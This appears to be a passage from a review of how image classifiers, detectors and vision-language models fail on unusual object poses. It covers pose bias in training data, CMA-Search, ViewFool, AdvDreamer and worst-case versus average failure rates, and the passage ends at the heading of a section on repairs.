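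In the second version, ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points from unusual pose, the smallest loss among the six factors. It lost 16.3 points from texture, 18.8 from context and 25.4 from occlusion. MobileNetV3, a smaller classifier, also lost least from pose, at 8.2 points. Pose mattered more for the detectors. Faster R-CNN lost 10.2 points from it, a quarter of its score. That was more than it lost from unusual shape or texture, but less than it lost from context, weather or occlusion.

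This order changed between versions. In the first version, ResNet-50 lost 11.4 points from unusual pose and 6.5 from unusual context. In the second, which contains far more photographs, some of them from a Chinese search engine, it lost more than twice as many points from context as from pose. The comparison evidently depends on how unusual the collected photographs are, and there is no common scale for judging whether a pose is as strange as a background.

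The loss from pose in OOD-CV is also much smaller than the average loss of 29.5 points in ObjectPose, and several differences could explain this. OOD-CV has ten categories instead of 1,000, so a classifier has fewer ways to be wrong. A pose counts as "unusual" in OOD-CV if it was missing from the training photographs, so it need not be as extreme as a bus on its roof. The classifiers were also pretrained on ImageNet, which may have included many of the poses missing from OOD-CV's training photographs.

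Zhao and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with three common methods of altering training images, which change colours and textures or blend pictures together. The best method raised accuracy in unusual weather from 71.5% to 75.6%, but accuracy on unusual poses stayed between 75.6% and 76.2%, compared with 76.1% without them. This fits the explanation that Noisy Student makes errors on renders because altering a flat photograph cannot show a network new sides of the object.

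Pose does more damage in combination with other changes. When both pose and context were unusual, ResNet-50's accuracy in the second version was 43.5%. If the two changes caused errors independently, the product rule from ObjectPose would predict

$$\frac{0.761 \times 0.651}{0.839} \approx 0.59$$

The actual accuracy was about 16 points below that. It was also 13 to 14 points below the prediction when unusual pose coincided with unusual texture, weather or occlusion. A plausible reason is that the classifier relies on familiar surroundings or surfaces when the view is strange, and vice versa. A photograph of an overturned car in a river, for example, has neither a familiar view nor familiar surroundings. The photographs with two unusual factors may also be harder in other ways.

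## Networks trained on every viewpoint: is pose bias in the data the cause?

The classifiers in OOD-CV lost accuracy on poses that the researchers had kept out of the training photographs, so missing views probably cause some of the errors. This supports pose bias, one of two explanations that Alcorn and colleagues gave for their results. The other was that networks are fragile even near familiar poses.

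If pose bias is the cause, errors should cluster at the poses missing from the training photographs, and a network trained evenly on all poses should make few errors at any of them. That network would still misclassify many objects after small rotations if the cause is fragility, and its errors would be scattered over all poses. Both causes could be present, and the 2018 results fit both. Inception-v3's correct answers clustered around certain angles, but rotating a correctly classified object by about 10° was often enough to make the network misclassify it.

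### Looking for the missing poses

Alcorn and colleagues' evidence for pose bias was a nearest-neighbour search using AlexNet's features. In the published examples (a phone, a school bus and a garbage truck), the retrieved training photographs mostly show poses different from those in the failing renders.

This evidence is indirect. AlexNet may measure similarity poorly for odd poses, and the team compared the pictures by eye. They also reported no control search with renders that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. If those renders also had no close matches, the plain grey background could be why. Even if a pose is missing from the training set, that doesn't prove its absence caused the error.

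The team also searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which cover all 1,000 categories. Some of the nearest photographs came from the category that Inception-v3 had wrongly chosen. The team picked these cases for display, so they show only that such matches can occur. They suggest that pose bias could produce a confident error because an unusual view of one object may resemble the usual view of another.

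*Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, by Mezuman and Weiss, gives more direct evidence that photographs favour certain views. They took 12 kinds of object, such as a car, a shoe and a horse, whose views people had rated in a psychology experiment, and sorted 100 to 400 Google Images results for each kind by view. For 11 of the 12, the most common view in the results was the one people had rated best, or its mirror image. For the horse, the most common view had the second-best rating.

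For larger collections, Mezuman and Weiss wrote a program that scores each image by how many others resemble it:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here d_ij is the difference between images i and j in their overall layout of edges, and σ sets how similar two images must be to count as a match. The image with the highest score has the most matches, and a person then checked whether those matches showed the same view. They applied this method to 552 mammal categories in ImageNet and 54 other categories, and found preferred views for hundreds of them. More than 60% of the categories favoured a side or front view, and 20% favoured an angle between the two.

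This confirms that ImageNet has a pose bias, but doesn't show how strong the bias is for vehicles. The method finds the most common view and doesn't measure how often rare ones appear. A category could have the same most common view whether none or 20 of its 1,300 photographs showed the object upside down.

Counting rare views requires a pose label for every object. *ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides such labels for more than 86,000 objects in 200 categories of the full ImageNet collection. Thirty trained annotators matched a 3D model to each object and recorded the object's distance, position and three rotation angles. Ma and colleagues used the labels mainly to test how well networks estimate an object's orientation, but researchers could also use them to compare a network's error rate at each pose with the number of photographs that show that pose. This would test the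 pose-bias explanation far more directly than the nearest-neighbour search did.

### Training and testing on the same range of views

Another approach is to remove the pose bias and see whether the errors disappear. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, did this with about half a million renders of objects from 11 categories. They rendered 40 3D models per category 1,000 times each, with random camera and light settings. The test images came from the same procedure, so no kind of view was common in testing but rare in training.

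Ten numbers described the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faced, three for which way was up, and one for the width of its view. The camera could be anywhere around the object, at a distance of 0.5 to 8 units, and could be upside down. There were one to four coloured lights, each described by 11 more numbers. Every object had the same plain material and the background never changed, so a network could not rely on colour or background cues such as yellow paint or a road.

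The networks still made many errors. A standard ResNet18 labelled 75% of new renders correctly, and accuracy across the seven networks ranged from 58% to 82%. Random guessing among the 11 categories would score 9%. On 3D models that were not in the training set, accuracy ranged from 59% to 74%, so memorising particular 3D models was not the main problem.

### Searching for errors near a correct answer

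Madan and colleagues then tested for fragility by searching for an error close to each correctly labelled render. They had found that following slopes through a differentiable renderer worked poorly, as it had in the 2018 experiment, so their method, CMA-Search, uses only trial and error:

1. Take a render that the network labels correctly and note its ten camera numbers.
2. Draw a batch of new settings at random from a cloud centred on those numbers, staying within the range used in training.
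3. Render and classify each one. If any label is wrong, stop and report that setting.
4. Otherwise, pick out the settings that gave the correct label the lowest probability.
5. Move the centre of the cloud towards those settings, stretch the cloud in the directions that lowered the probability, and return to step 2. Give up after 15 rounds.

The search over lights works the same way, with the camera fixed.

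| Network | Accuracy on new renders | Camera search found an error | Average camera change | Light search found an error | Average light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
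| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

*The changes are percentages of the range of the settings, averaged over successful searches. The last three networks are transformers, and the other four are convolutional.*

The camera changes are small. If 1.83% refers to the 16-unit diameter of the largest sphere of camera positions, it is about 0.29 units. For a camera 4 units from the object, a sideways move of that size changes the viewing angle by about 4°, less than the 8° to 10° turns in the 2018 sensitivity test. Two of the networks were designed to handle shifts within a 2D image, but for about half of their correct answers, the search still found errors nearby.

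The success rates are limited evidence of fragility because the networks make many errors anyway. ResNet18 is wrong on 25% of random renders, so a batch of ten would contain at least one error 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The success rates also follow ordinary accuracy closely. The Anti-Aliased Network was the most accurate and had the lowest rate, while the three transformers were the least accurate and had the highest. Better evidence is how close the errors were to correct answers.

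The rates are also imprecise. Each comes from ten repeats with only 20 starting images, so the gap between ResNet18's 71% and the transformers' 85% is only weak evidence of a real difference.

### Where the errors fall

Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of the misclassified renders and found no clear pattern. Errors occurred at all camera positions and fields of view, whether the camera was upright or upside down.

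They took this as a sign of a widespread weakness, but it is also evidence that pose bias contributed to the earlier failures. Inception-v3, trained on photographs, did well around certain angles and badly elsewhere, while networks trained on evenly spread views showed no such pattern. The comparison is loose, since the networks and objects differ and a plot can hide moderate differences, but it suggests that the training photographs determine which poses a network handles well. Pose bias does not explain the scattered errors that remain.

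One possibility is that the training views were still too far apart. For evenly spread orientations, the share that lies within an angle θ of any given one is

$$\frac{\theta - \sin\theta}{\pi} \approx \frac{\theta^3}{6\pi}$$

with θ in radians. With 1,000 random views of one 3D model, a new view has an even chance of being more than 13.5° from the nearest of them. The other 39 models in the category help to fill these gaps, but distance, framing and lighting vary too, so close matches are rare. Some of what looks like fragility could therefore be thin coverage, which more training images might repair.

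Madan and colleagues found support for this in a much simpler task. They drew random points from two separate regions of a space with 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. Every coordinate lay between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Small networks told the classes apart with over 99% accuracy, yet CMA-Search found an error near almost every correctly classified point. The errors became rarer only with very large training sets. The required size was almost 100 times larger for 100 dimensions than for 20, and for 500 dimensions even 10 million points were not enough.

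Something besides the data also mattered. The team took a 20-dimensional network that had resisted the search and retrained it, changing either the training points or the random starting weights. The search succeeded from only 8% of starting points when the training points were redrawn, but from 99% when only the starting weights were new. That second network was trained on the same data as the original, so pose bias cannot explain the difference between them.

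Madan and colleagues' explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, most points lie close to a boundary between classes, so a small error in where the network places that boundary affects many points. This fits the simple task, where the errors lay along the boundary between the two classes. It is harder to apply to the renders, because a car remains a car whatever the camera settings, so no true class boundary exists among those settings. The team also acknowledges that the boundary between two object categories is hard to define.

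They also ran the search on ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a photograph would look from a slightly different position. They found errors for both ResNet18 and CLIP. These are individual examples rather than error rates, and the program's distortions may have contributed to the errors.

### Withholding some views of some objects

Web photographs show some objects from many sides and others from only a few. The effect of this pose bias depends heavily on whether a network can apply what it learns from the first group to the second. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* by withholding certain pairs of category and viewpoint from training.

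One of their datasets has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six viewing directions, which gives 36 combinations. The team set aside six combinations for testing, which included each category and each direction exactly once. A network might train on buses from the front and tanks from the side, but never on buses from the side. The team varied how many of the other 30 combinations the training set contained, but kept its size at 70,000 photographs. With 18 combinations, each has about 3,900 photographs, and with all 30, each would have about 2,300.

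As the training set covered more combinations, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially, even though each training combination had fewer photographs, while accuracy on the combinations it included fell somewhat. The team found the same trends with 15,000 realistic renders of five car models, seen from angles ranging from front to side, and with handwritten digits that varied in size and position.

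The team also tested whether more combinations helped only because they included angles closer to the withheld ones. It began with the closest angles and added only more distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose, so variety itself helped.

The networks had to predict both category and viewpoint, and the main score combines accuracy on the two. Separate networks for the two tasks did much better on combinations withheld from training than one network that shared its layers between the tasks, even when the separate networks had far fewer units. On combinations seen in training, the shared network did equally well or slightly better. Both designs had the same training data, so a network's design also affects how well it generalizes to missing views.

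To study the reason, Madan and colleagues scored individual units in the last convolutional layer. A useful unit for recognising buses should respond much more to buses than to other categories, and about equally to a bus from any side. They measured the first property as selectivity S and the second as invariance I, then combined them:

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

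Here â is the unit's average response to its preferred category, ā is its average response to the others, and a_max and a_min are its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. A unit that averages 0.8 for buses and 0.2 for other vehicles has S = 0.6. If its response to buses varies between 0.7 and 0.9, then I = 0.8 and Γ is about 0.69. Typical scores, like accuracy, rose with the number of combinations in training and were higher in the separate networks. This correlation doesn't prove that high-scoring units cause the improvement in accuracy.

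### Any orientation for some objects, a narrow range for others

The turntable photographs and car renders never show a vehicle on its side or roof. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) used the full range of rotations in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. In most experiments, they trained a network to tell apart 50 individual objects of one kind, such as 50 aeroplanes, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

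In training, between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation, and the rest appeared only in a narrow range. In one version, an aeroplane could turn fully about one axis but by no more than about 6° and 14° either way about the other two, a range that covers less than 1% of all orientations. Each object had 4,000 training images, always centred and under the same lighting.

Accuracy reached 100% on new images of objects and orientations covered in training. So a small network can learn to recognise an object from any side when its training images cover every side and little else varies. Cooper and colleagues did not run a search like CMA-Search on these networks, so the networks could still misclassify images close to ones they classify correctly.

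The crucial test used the other objects in orientations missing from their training images. Accuracy there rose as more of the 50 objects appeared in every orientation. Training on aeroplanes in all orientations even helped with abstract 3D shapes. But the gain came mainly from in-plane rotations of views that the training images already contained. To measure how close a new orientation comes to this, the team found the axis about which the object would have to turn to get there from a training orientation. Their score is

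$$E = \max_{s}\,|\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{e}_s|$$

where **c** is the direction of the camera, **e**_s is the axis for training orientation s, and both have length 1. If the axis points straight at the camera, E is 1 and the object merely turns within the picture. A value of 0 means that even the best available axis lies at right angles to the camera's direction, so the turn brings other sides into view.

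The team combined this score with two others, one for small turns and one for views with a matching outline, such as an aeroplane from the front and from behind. The combination predicted the pattern of successes with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition. Accuracy was at or below chance in the orientations it classed as hard. The team had fitted the combination to the networks' results, so the divide between easy and hard orientations probably looks sharper than it would with a rule fixed in advance.

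Pose bias can push accuracy below chance. Suppose 40 aeroplanes appear from below in training and ten never do. Every training view from below then has one of those 40 names, so the network may choose one of them even when the picture shows one of the other ten. Similarly, an ImageNet classifier may learn to associate a certain outline with some other category and never with "school bus".

The results held for three convolutional designs and a transformer, and pretraining ResNet18 on ImageNet made little difference. Adding randomly rotated copies of the flat images to the training set made accuracy high in the orientations that were already easier. This agrees with the ObjectPose results for Noisy Student, which was also trained on rotated images.

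### How much each explanation can account for

Missing views in the training data can be enough to cause almost total failure. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, the same network recognised some aeroplanes from every side but did no better than chance on other aeroplanes from many of the same angles. The only relevant difference between the two groups was which views of them the training images contained. Pose bias could therefore account for most of the failures on vehicles that are far from upright.

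Pose bias probably has a less extreme effect in ImageNet, whose photographs show most vehicles from the front, the sides and the back. Each ImageNet vehicle category also contains many different vehicles, so an unusual photograph of one bus can help a network recognise another. Cooper and colleagues' task ruled this out because every aeroplane had its own label.

Pose bias is a weaker explanation for errors after small turns, such as when a slightly rotated fire engine is classified as a "school bus". CMA-Search found the same kind of error in networks trained without pose bias. Fragility to small changes and sparse coverage of poses in the training data are both plausible causes, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

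These results don't show exactly how much of the failure comes from pose bias in the training data. ResNet18, trained without pose bias, had an error rate of 25%, compared with 97% for Inception-v3. The training photographs may not explain the whole difference, because ResNet18 also had 11 labels to choose from instead of 1,000, and its objects had no distinctive colours or textures. A fair comparison would train the same network twice on equal numbers of renders, once with upright objects and once with objects in every orientation, and test both versions on the same random poses.

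Results from these synthetic training sets may also not apply to networks trained on billions of web images. The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, whereas the most accurate ones in ObjectPose were large and trained on very large datasets. Pose is also related to setting in web photographs, where overturned cars usually appear at accident scenes, but the renders in the CMA-Search study had a constant background.

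The web also contains some photographs of rare poses. If one bus photograph in 10,000 showed the bus on its side, ImageNet's 1,300 school buses would probably include none, but a collection with a million bus photographs would include about 100. Experiments that train on evenly spread views or withhold some views completely can't show whether 100 such photographs among a million ordinary ones would be enough for a network to learn the pose.

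## Searching for the worst viewpoint of a real object: ViewFool and AdvDreamer

A network trained on billions of images could handle most views of an object and still fail on a few. Random sampling can miss those few, so some researchers search for them. Alcorn and colleagues' targeted search in 2018 used purchased 3D models. Most of these match no particular real object, so it was hard to check with a camera whether a pose that fooled the network in the renderer would also fool it in reality. Two later methods instead build the 3D model from photographs of a real object. ViewFool needs about 100 photographs, and AdvDreamer needs one.

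### A 3D object made from photographs

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) represented each object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. The density is high in solid matter and near zero in empty air. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a line from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along it and adds up the colours, giving most weight to the first dense points. Training adjusts the network until its renders match photographs of the object pixel by pixel. The network can then produce views that nobody photographed, though these may be blurred or smudged.

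### Searching for a region instead of a single view

ViewFool moves the camera and keeps the object still. The viewpoint v consists of three angles, ψ, θ and φ, and three shifts. The camera could circle the object completely (ψ), tilt by up to 30° either way (θ), and take any value of φ from 20° to 160°. It started 4 units away and could shift by up to 1 unit along one axis and 0.5 along the other two. Dong and colleagues set these limits to keep the objects recognisable to people. If all orientations are weighted equally, the angles cover about 19% of them, and the range of distances is much narrower than in the 2018 experiment.

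Within these limits the program looks for a probability distribution p over viewpoints, so that most views drawn from it fool the classifier:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[\log p(v)]$$

R(v) is the NeRF's image from viewpoint v, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The first term is the average of the loss L over viewpoints drawn from p, and L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. H is the entropy of p, which grows as p spreads out, and λ is the weight on that entropy. With λ = 0, the best p would put all its probability on the single worst viewpoint, because the average loss cannot exceed the maximum.

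Finding a range of views matters because nobody can hold a camera at exactly the computed position. If only one precise view fools the classifier, a photographer will probably miss it. A range also guards against flaws in the NeRF, since a smudge in the render that confuses the classifier from one angle is unlikely to do so across a range of angles.

To keep every view within the limits, the program draws a number u from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, then sets v = a · tanh(u) + b. For φ, a is 70° and b is 90°, so u = 0.5 gives 90° + 70° × 0.46, or about 122°. Whatever the value of u, φ stays between 20° and 160°. At each of 100 steps, the program renders 50 such views and adjusts μ and σ to make views with the highest loss more likely. It uses only the classifier's outputs, which avoids calculating gradients through the NeRF. That would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics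 memory for one 400 × 400 image. Reconstructing each object still took about 6.5 hours on one graphics card, and searching for its worst views took about 4.5 more.

Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the typical spread of ψ from 4.6° to 21.6°, of θ from 1.7° to 3.4°, and of φ from 2.5° to 7.5°. Together, these increases make the region of angles about 29 times as large, yet ResNet-50 misclassified 89% of the views drawn from it, compared with 92% for the smaller region. Dong and colleagues also shifted the camera at random by 1 to 10% of each range, and the broader search was more robust to these shifts.

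### How often the classifiers failed

The main experiment used 100 ready-made 3D models instead of photographed objects, to make the evaluation fairer and easier to reproduce. The team could also compare a NeRF's image with an exact render from the same viewpoint. They trained each NeRF on 100 renders from the upper hemisphere and ran the search against ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
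|---|---|---|
| Renders used to train the NeRFs | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the limits | 54% | 48% |
| Views drawn from the region found | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of the region, NeRF image | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the region, original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

*Share of images misclassified in the ViewFool experiment, with λ = 0.01.*

ViewFool could fool a classifier without showing an unfamiliar side of the object. When Dong and colleagues allowed only changes equivalent to rotating, shifting, scaling or cropping a flat picture, the view at the centre of the distribution ViewFool found still fooled ResNet-50 for 85% of objects. With a narrower range of rotations (ψ limited to 45° either way, θ to 7.5° and φ to 17.5°), the rate was 79%. Abbas and Deny similarly found that a familiar side at an odd angle caused many errors.

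Views found against ResNet-50 also fooled nine other networks, at rates from 60% for the transformer Swin-B to 90% for MLP-Mixer, with Inception-v3 at 82%. Dong and colleagues call this high transferability, but they give no error rates for these nine networks on random views. If Swin-B's error rate on random views was close to ViT-B/16's 48%, the search added only about 12 points. Views found against ViT-B/16 fooled Swin-B at nearly the same rate (59%) as those found against ResNet-50, and both sets fooled another transformer, DeiT-B, at a rate of 69%. Views found against a transformer were therefore no more effective against these two transformers than views found against a convolutional network, which suggests that many difficult views are common to both designs.

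### Is it the view or the NeRF?

The last two rows of the table show ViewFool's control for blur and smudges in the NeRF images. ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the NeRF images at the centre of the region and 91% of exact renders from the same viewpoints, so flaws in the reconstruction can explain only a small part of the failures that the full search found.

Flaws in the NeRF played a larger part when the camera could shift but not rotate. ResNet-50 then failed on 67% of the NeRF images but only 46% of the exact renders, and ViT-B/16 failed on 59% and 32%, respectively. When few views are truly bad, the search evidently ends up at views where the NeRF is flawed. The team measured the 54% figure for random views only on NeRF images, so it can't be compared with exact renders.

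Other researchers have studied these flaws directly. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) compared object detectors on real and NeRF-rendered driving images, and found that further training could make the detectors more robust to NeRF artefacts. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (2024) describes tests of vision systems on pairs of real and NeRF images from the same pose. Such pairs from random viewpoints would have shown how much of ViewFool's 54% was due to the view.

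Dong and colleagues did test real objects. They photographed eight with a phone, reconstructed them, searched for bad views, and then filmed each object from around the view at the centre. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of the eight: two warplanes, a pineapple, a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and a French loaf. It labelled the bus "harmonica", with 99.6% confidence for the NeRF image and 39 to 69% for the frames shown in the paper. It misclassified none of the frames of the eighth object, an orange, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side.

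The phone test used real frames, so NeRF flaws did not cause these errors. But the team did not film the same objects from random angles. If real objects behaved like the 3D models, a random angle would have fooled ResNet-50 about half the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the bad views also fool the classifier on real objects than that the search was needed to find them.

### ImageNet-V

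Dong and colleagues published 10,000 of the NeRF images as a benchmark called ImageNet-V, so that others could test classifiers without repeating the search. It shows each of the 100 objects on a white background from 100 viewpoints, drawn from the regions the search found when attacking ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views of the objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The two best were large transformers, which scored 49.85% and 47.40%. Training with altered 2D images did not help much.

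Some networks outside that group of 40 score higher. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024), a paper on training networks to give consistent outputs across viewpoints, lists scores for existing CLIP-type networks without that training. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 60.3% on ImageNet-V, and MetaCLIP, a network of the same size trained on 2.5 billion image-caption pairs, scored 77.3%. On a second collection, ImageNet-V+, they scored 45.8% and 66.4%.

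The search ran against ResNet-50, so these scores measure how well each network handles views that are hard for that older network, rather than its own worst views. MetaCLIP, a newer network, recognises most of them (77.3%), but a new search against MetaCLIP could still find others that it misses.

### AdvDreamer and the single photograph

Taking 100 photographs of every object is impractical for a large test, and ViewFool's objects mostly sat on plain white. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, replaced the photographs with generative models, which fill in whatever a single picture does not show. Ruan and colleagues presented the revised work at a computer vision conference in October 2025. For each picture, AdvDreamer works as follows:

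1. A segmentation program cuts out the main object, and an image generator fills the hole with plausible background.
2. A reconstruction model, TripoSR, estimates the object's whole 3D form from the cut-out, including the sides that the photograph does not show.
3. The program rotates, shifts and rescales this form and renders it.
4. Another image generator blends the render into the background and adds shadows.

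AdvDreamer defines each new pose by three angles, two shifts and a scale. One angle could take any value, but the other two had ranges of only 40° and 20°, according to the supplement to *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2025). These ranges cover about 2% of all orientations, a tenth of the share ViewFool covered. The scale could vary from half to one and a half times the original.

As in ViewFool, the program searches for a distribution over poses Θ:

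$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta\sim p}\big[-\log P(y \mid X') + N(X')\big]$$

X′ is the edited image. P is the probability that a CLIP-type network gives the correct label. N is a naturalness score, the average of one mark for visual quality and one for physical plausibility. The published formula has a minus sign before N, which would reward unnatural images, but the description makes clear that the method should favour natural ones.

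The search belongs to the same family as Madan and colleagues' CMA-Search. In each of 15 rounds, it selects the ten images that lower P the most, keeps the five most natural of them, and moves the distribution towards their poses. The search takes about 16.5 minutes per photograph.

### Accuracy on the edited images

Ruan and colleagues ran the search on 300 ImageNet photographs from 30 categories, and on pictures from an image generator.

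| Network and pictures | Original | Random pose | Region found | Centre of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, photographs | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14, photographs | 96.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, photographs | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, generated | 98.0% | 89.9% | 86.0% | 62.3% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, generated | 93.4% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 61.3% |

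*Top-1 accuracy on AdvDreamer's images. OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 are open networks trained on images with captions.*

At the centre of AdvDreamer's region of poses, accuracy on photographs fell by 65 to 80 points, but across the whole region it was only 7 to 10 points lower than for random poses. AdvDreamer's worst images therefore seem to depend on a narrow choice of pose, or on chance features of a single generated picture, whereas ViewFool's regions reduced accuracy nearly throughout.

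The worst images also transferred between models. BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 was right on 32.0% of the worst images made against OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, 25 points below its 57.0% on random poses.

The team reports that the performance of GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024, fell by nearly 50% on open-ended tasks when it was given images made to fool OpenAI's CLIP. SPICE, an automatic measure of caption quality, fell by about that much on photographs from COCO, from 14.2 to 7.3. CIDEr and BLEU, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions, fell by 60% and 52% on the same photographs. The grades GPT-4 gave the captions, out of 30, fell less, by 36%, from 25.0 to 16.1. Accuracy on questions about images fell by a third, from 75.4% to 50.3%.

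These results have no random-pose baseline. The reference captions and answers also appear to be those written for the original photographs. If the edit changed the scene, an accurate description of the new image could score worse than an accurate description of the original.

### Could generated artefacts cause the errors?

AdvDreamer can go wrong in more ways than ViewFool because it invents the hidden sides of the object. If TripoSR gives a truck a shapeless rear and the program turns the rear towards the camera, the network may fail because the picture no longer shows a truck.

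The naturalness score is the team's main safeguard. Ruan and colleagues trained a network to predict it from about 100,000 images, which GPT-4o had scored and volunteers had checked. On 175 test images, the network's score was within one point of a person's 67.8% of the time. This is weak agreement, because always guessing the middle of the five-point scale would be within one point 60% of the time if people's scores were evenly spread.

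The table gives another reason for doubt. With random poses, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 dropped 35 points on photographs but only 8 on generated pictures, although the range of poses was apparently the same. For a generated picture, the pipeline can create the object and background separately, which avoids the difficult step of cutting the object out of a photograph. Poor cut-outs and reconstructions may therefore explain much of the 35-point drop, although the photographs could also be harder in other ways.

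Ruan and colleagues compare the edited images with untouched photographs, so any drop in accuracy combines the effects of editing and pose. As a simple control, they could have cut out the object, reconstructed it, and put it back in its original pose to measure the effect of editing alone.

Their test with real objects is more convincing. They took 12 objects, including a fire truck, a laptop and a trash bin, used AdvDreamer to search for a bad pose for each, and filmed the objects in those poses. OpenCLIP correctly classified all 12 ordinary photographs, none of the 12 edited images, and 51.3% of the 3,807 video frames. About half of the failures therefore disappeared with a real camera, because of some mixture of artefacts in the edited images and imprecise placement of the real objects. Such artefacts cannot explain the failures that remained.

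Accuracy varies widely between the objects behind the 51.3% average. The supplement to *AdvDreamer Unveils* gives 1% or less for the fire truck, the water jug and the trash bin, and above 99% for the laptop and the shoe. The average covers only 12 objects, so replacing two or three of them could have changed it considerably.

The supplement also compares images from several sources in the categories they share. GPT-4o failed on 38.4% of AdvDreamer's images, 4.5% of ViewFool's and none of ObjectNet's photographs. ViewFool's images scored as less natural than AdvDreamer's, so blur alone evidently does not confuse GPT-4o. Its higher failure rate on AdvDreamer's images could come from searching against a stronger network, or from invented shapes that look sharp but wrong.

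### MM3DTBench

Ruan and colleagues built MM3DTBench, a benchmark of 215 images for vision-language models, from the most difficult edited images and their physical reproductions. For each question, the model is given the object's location in the picture, such as "on the right side of the table", and has to identify the object, either by choosing from four options or by answering in its own words.

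| Model | Four options | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| CogVLM | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| InternVL | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3 | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| LRV-Instruction | 23.7% | 13.0% |

*Accuracy of six of the 13 models tested on MM3DTBench.*

A random guess among four options would score 25%, so the weakest model did no better than chance. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark includes no scores for people or for the same objects before editing, so a low score may reflect the pose, the editing or a model's general difficulty with such questions. The answer format also affects the result, since GPT-4o scored 22 points lower without the options.

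### Worst-case and average failure rates

The headline figures from these searches answer a different question from the 97% of 2018. An average failure rate is the share of views that a network gets wrong. A worst-case rate is the share of objects with at least one view that it gets wrong:

$$F_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N} P_v(\text{failure on } o), \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N} \max_v\, \mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } o \text{ from } v]$$

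Here N is the number of objects, and **1** equals one if the network fails and zero otherwise. If every object had one bad view in a thousand, the average rate would be 0.1% and the worst-case rate 100%. A search can only underestimate the worst-case rate, because it may miss a bad view.

The two rates can be far apart, as the same kind of search on robots shows. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They turned objects in simulated tasks to any orientation, such as that of a knocked-over cup.

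| System | Unchanged | Random poses or views | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ViewFool) | 19% | 54% | 98% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (AdvDreamer, photographs) | 2% | 37% | 82% |
| π0.5, a robot model (Eva-VLA) | 4% | 35% | 86% |

*Failure rates in three searches. The ranges of poses differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.*

On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time with the rotations the search found. When Liu and colleagues made the distribution of rotations ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. The robot's failures also include grasping errors as well as recognition errors, since a cup on its side is harder to grasp even for a system that recognizes it.

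A worst-case search also tends to find views from which no one could identify the object, unless its limits exclude them. *Not all Views are Created Equal* distinguishes uncommon views from accidental ones, which hide an object's structure, such as an edge-on view of a painting. Dong and colleagues describe their worst views as easy for people to recognise but report no experiment with people.

Even the random column does not measure the failure rate in everyday use, because it gives a bird's-eye view or a strong tilt the same weight as a familiar view. Suppose one view in 20 came from ViewFool's random range and the rest were ordinary. ResNet-50's overall failure rate would be 0.95 × 19% + 0.05 × 54%, or about 21%, barely above the 19% for ordinary views alone. The worst-case rate matters more when someone can choose a pose to cause a failure, or when a single failure would have serious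 consequences.

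## Two repairs: training on failing poses, and choosing a more typical view at test time

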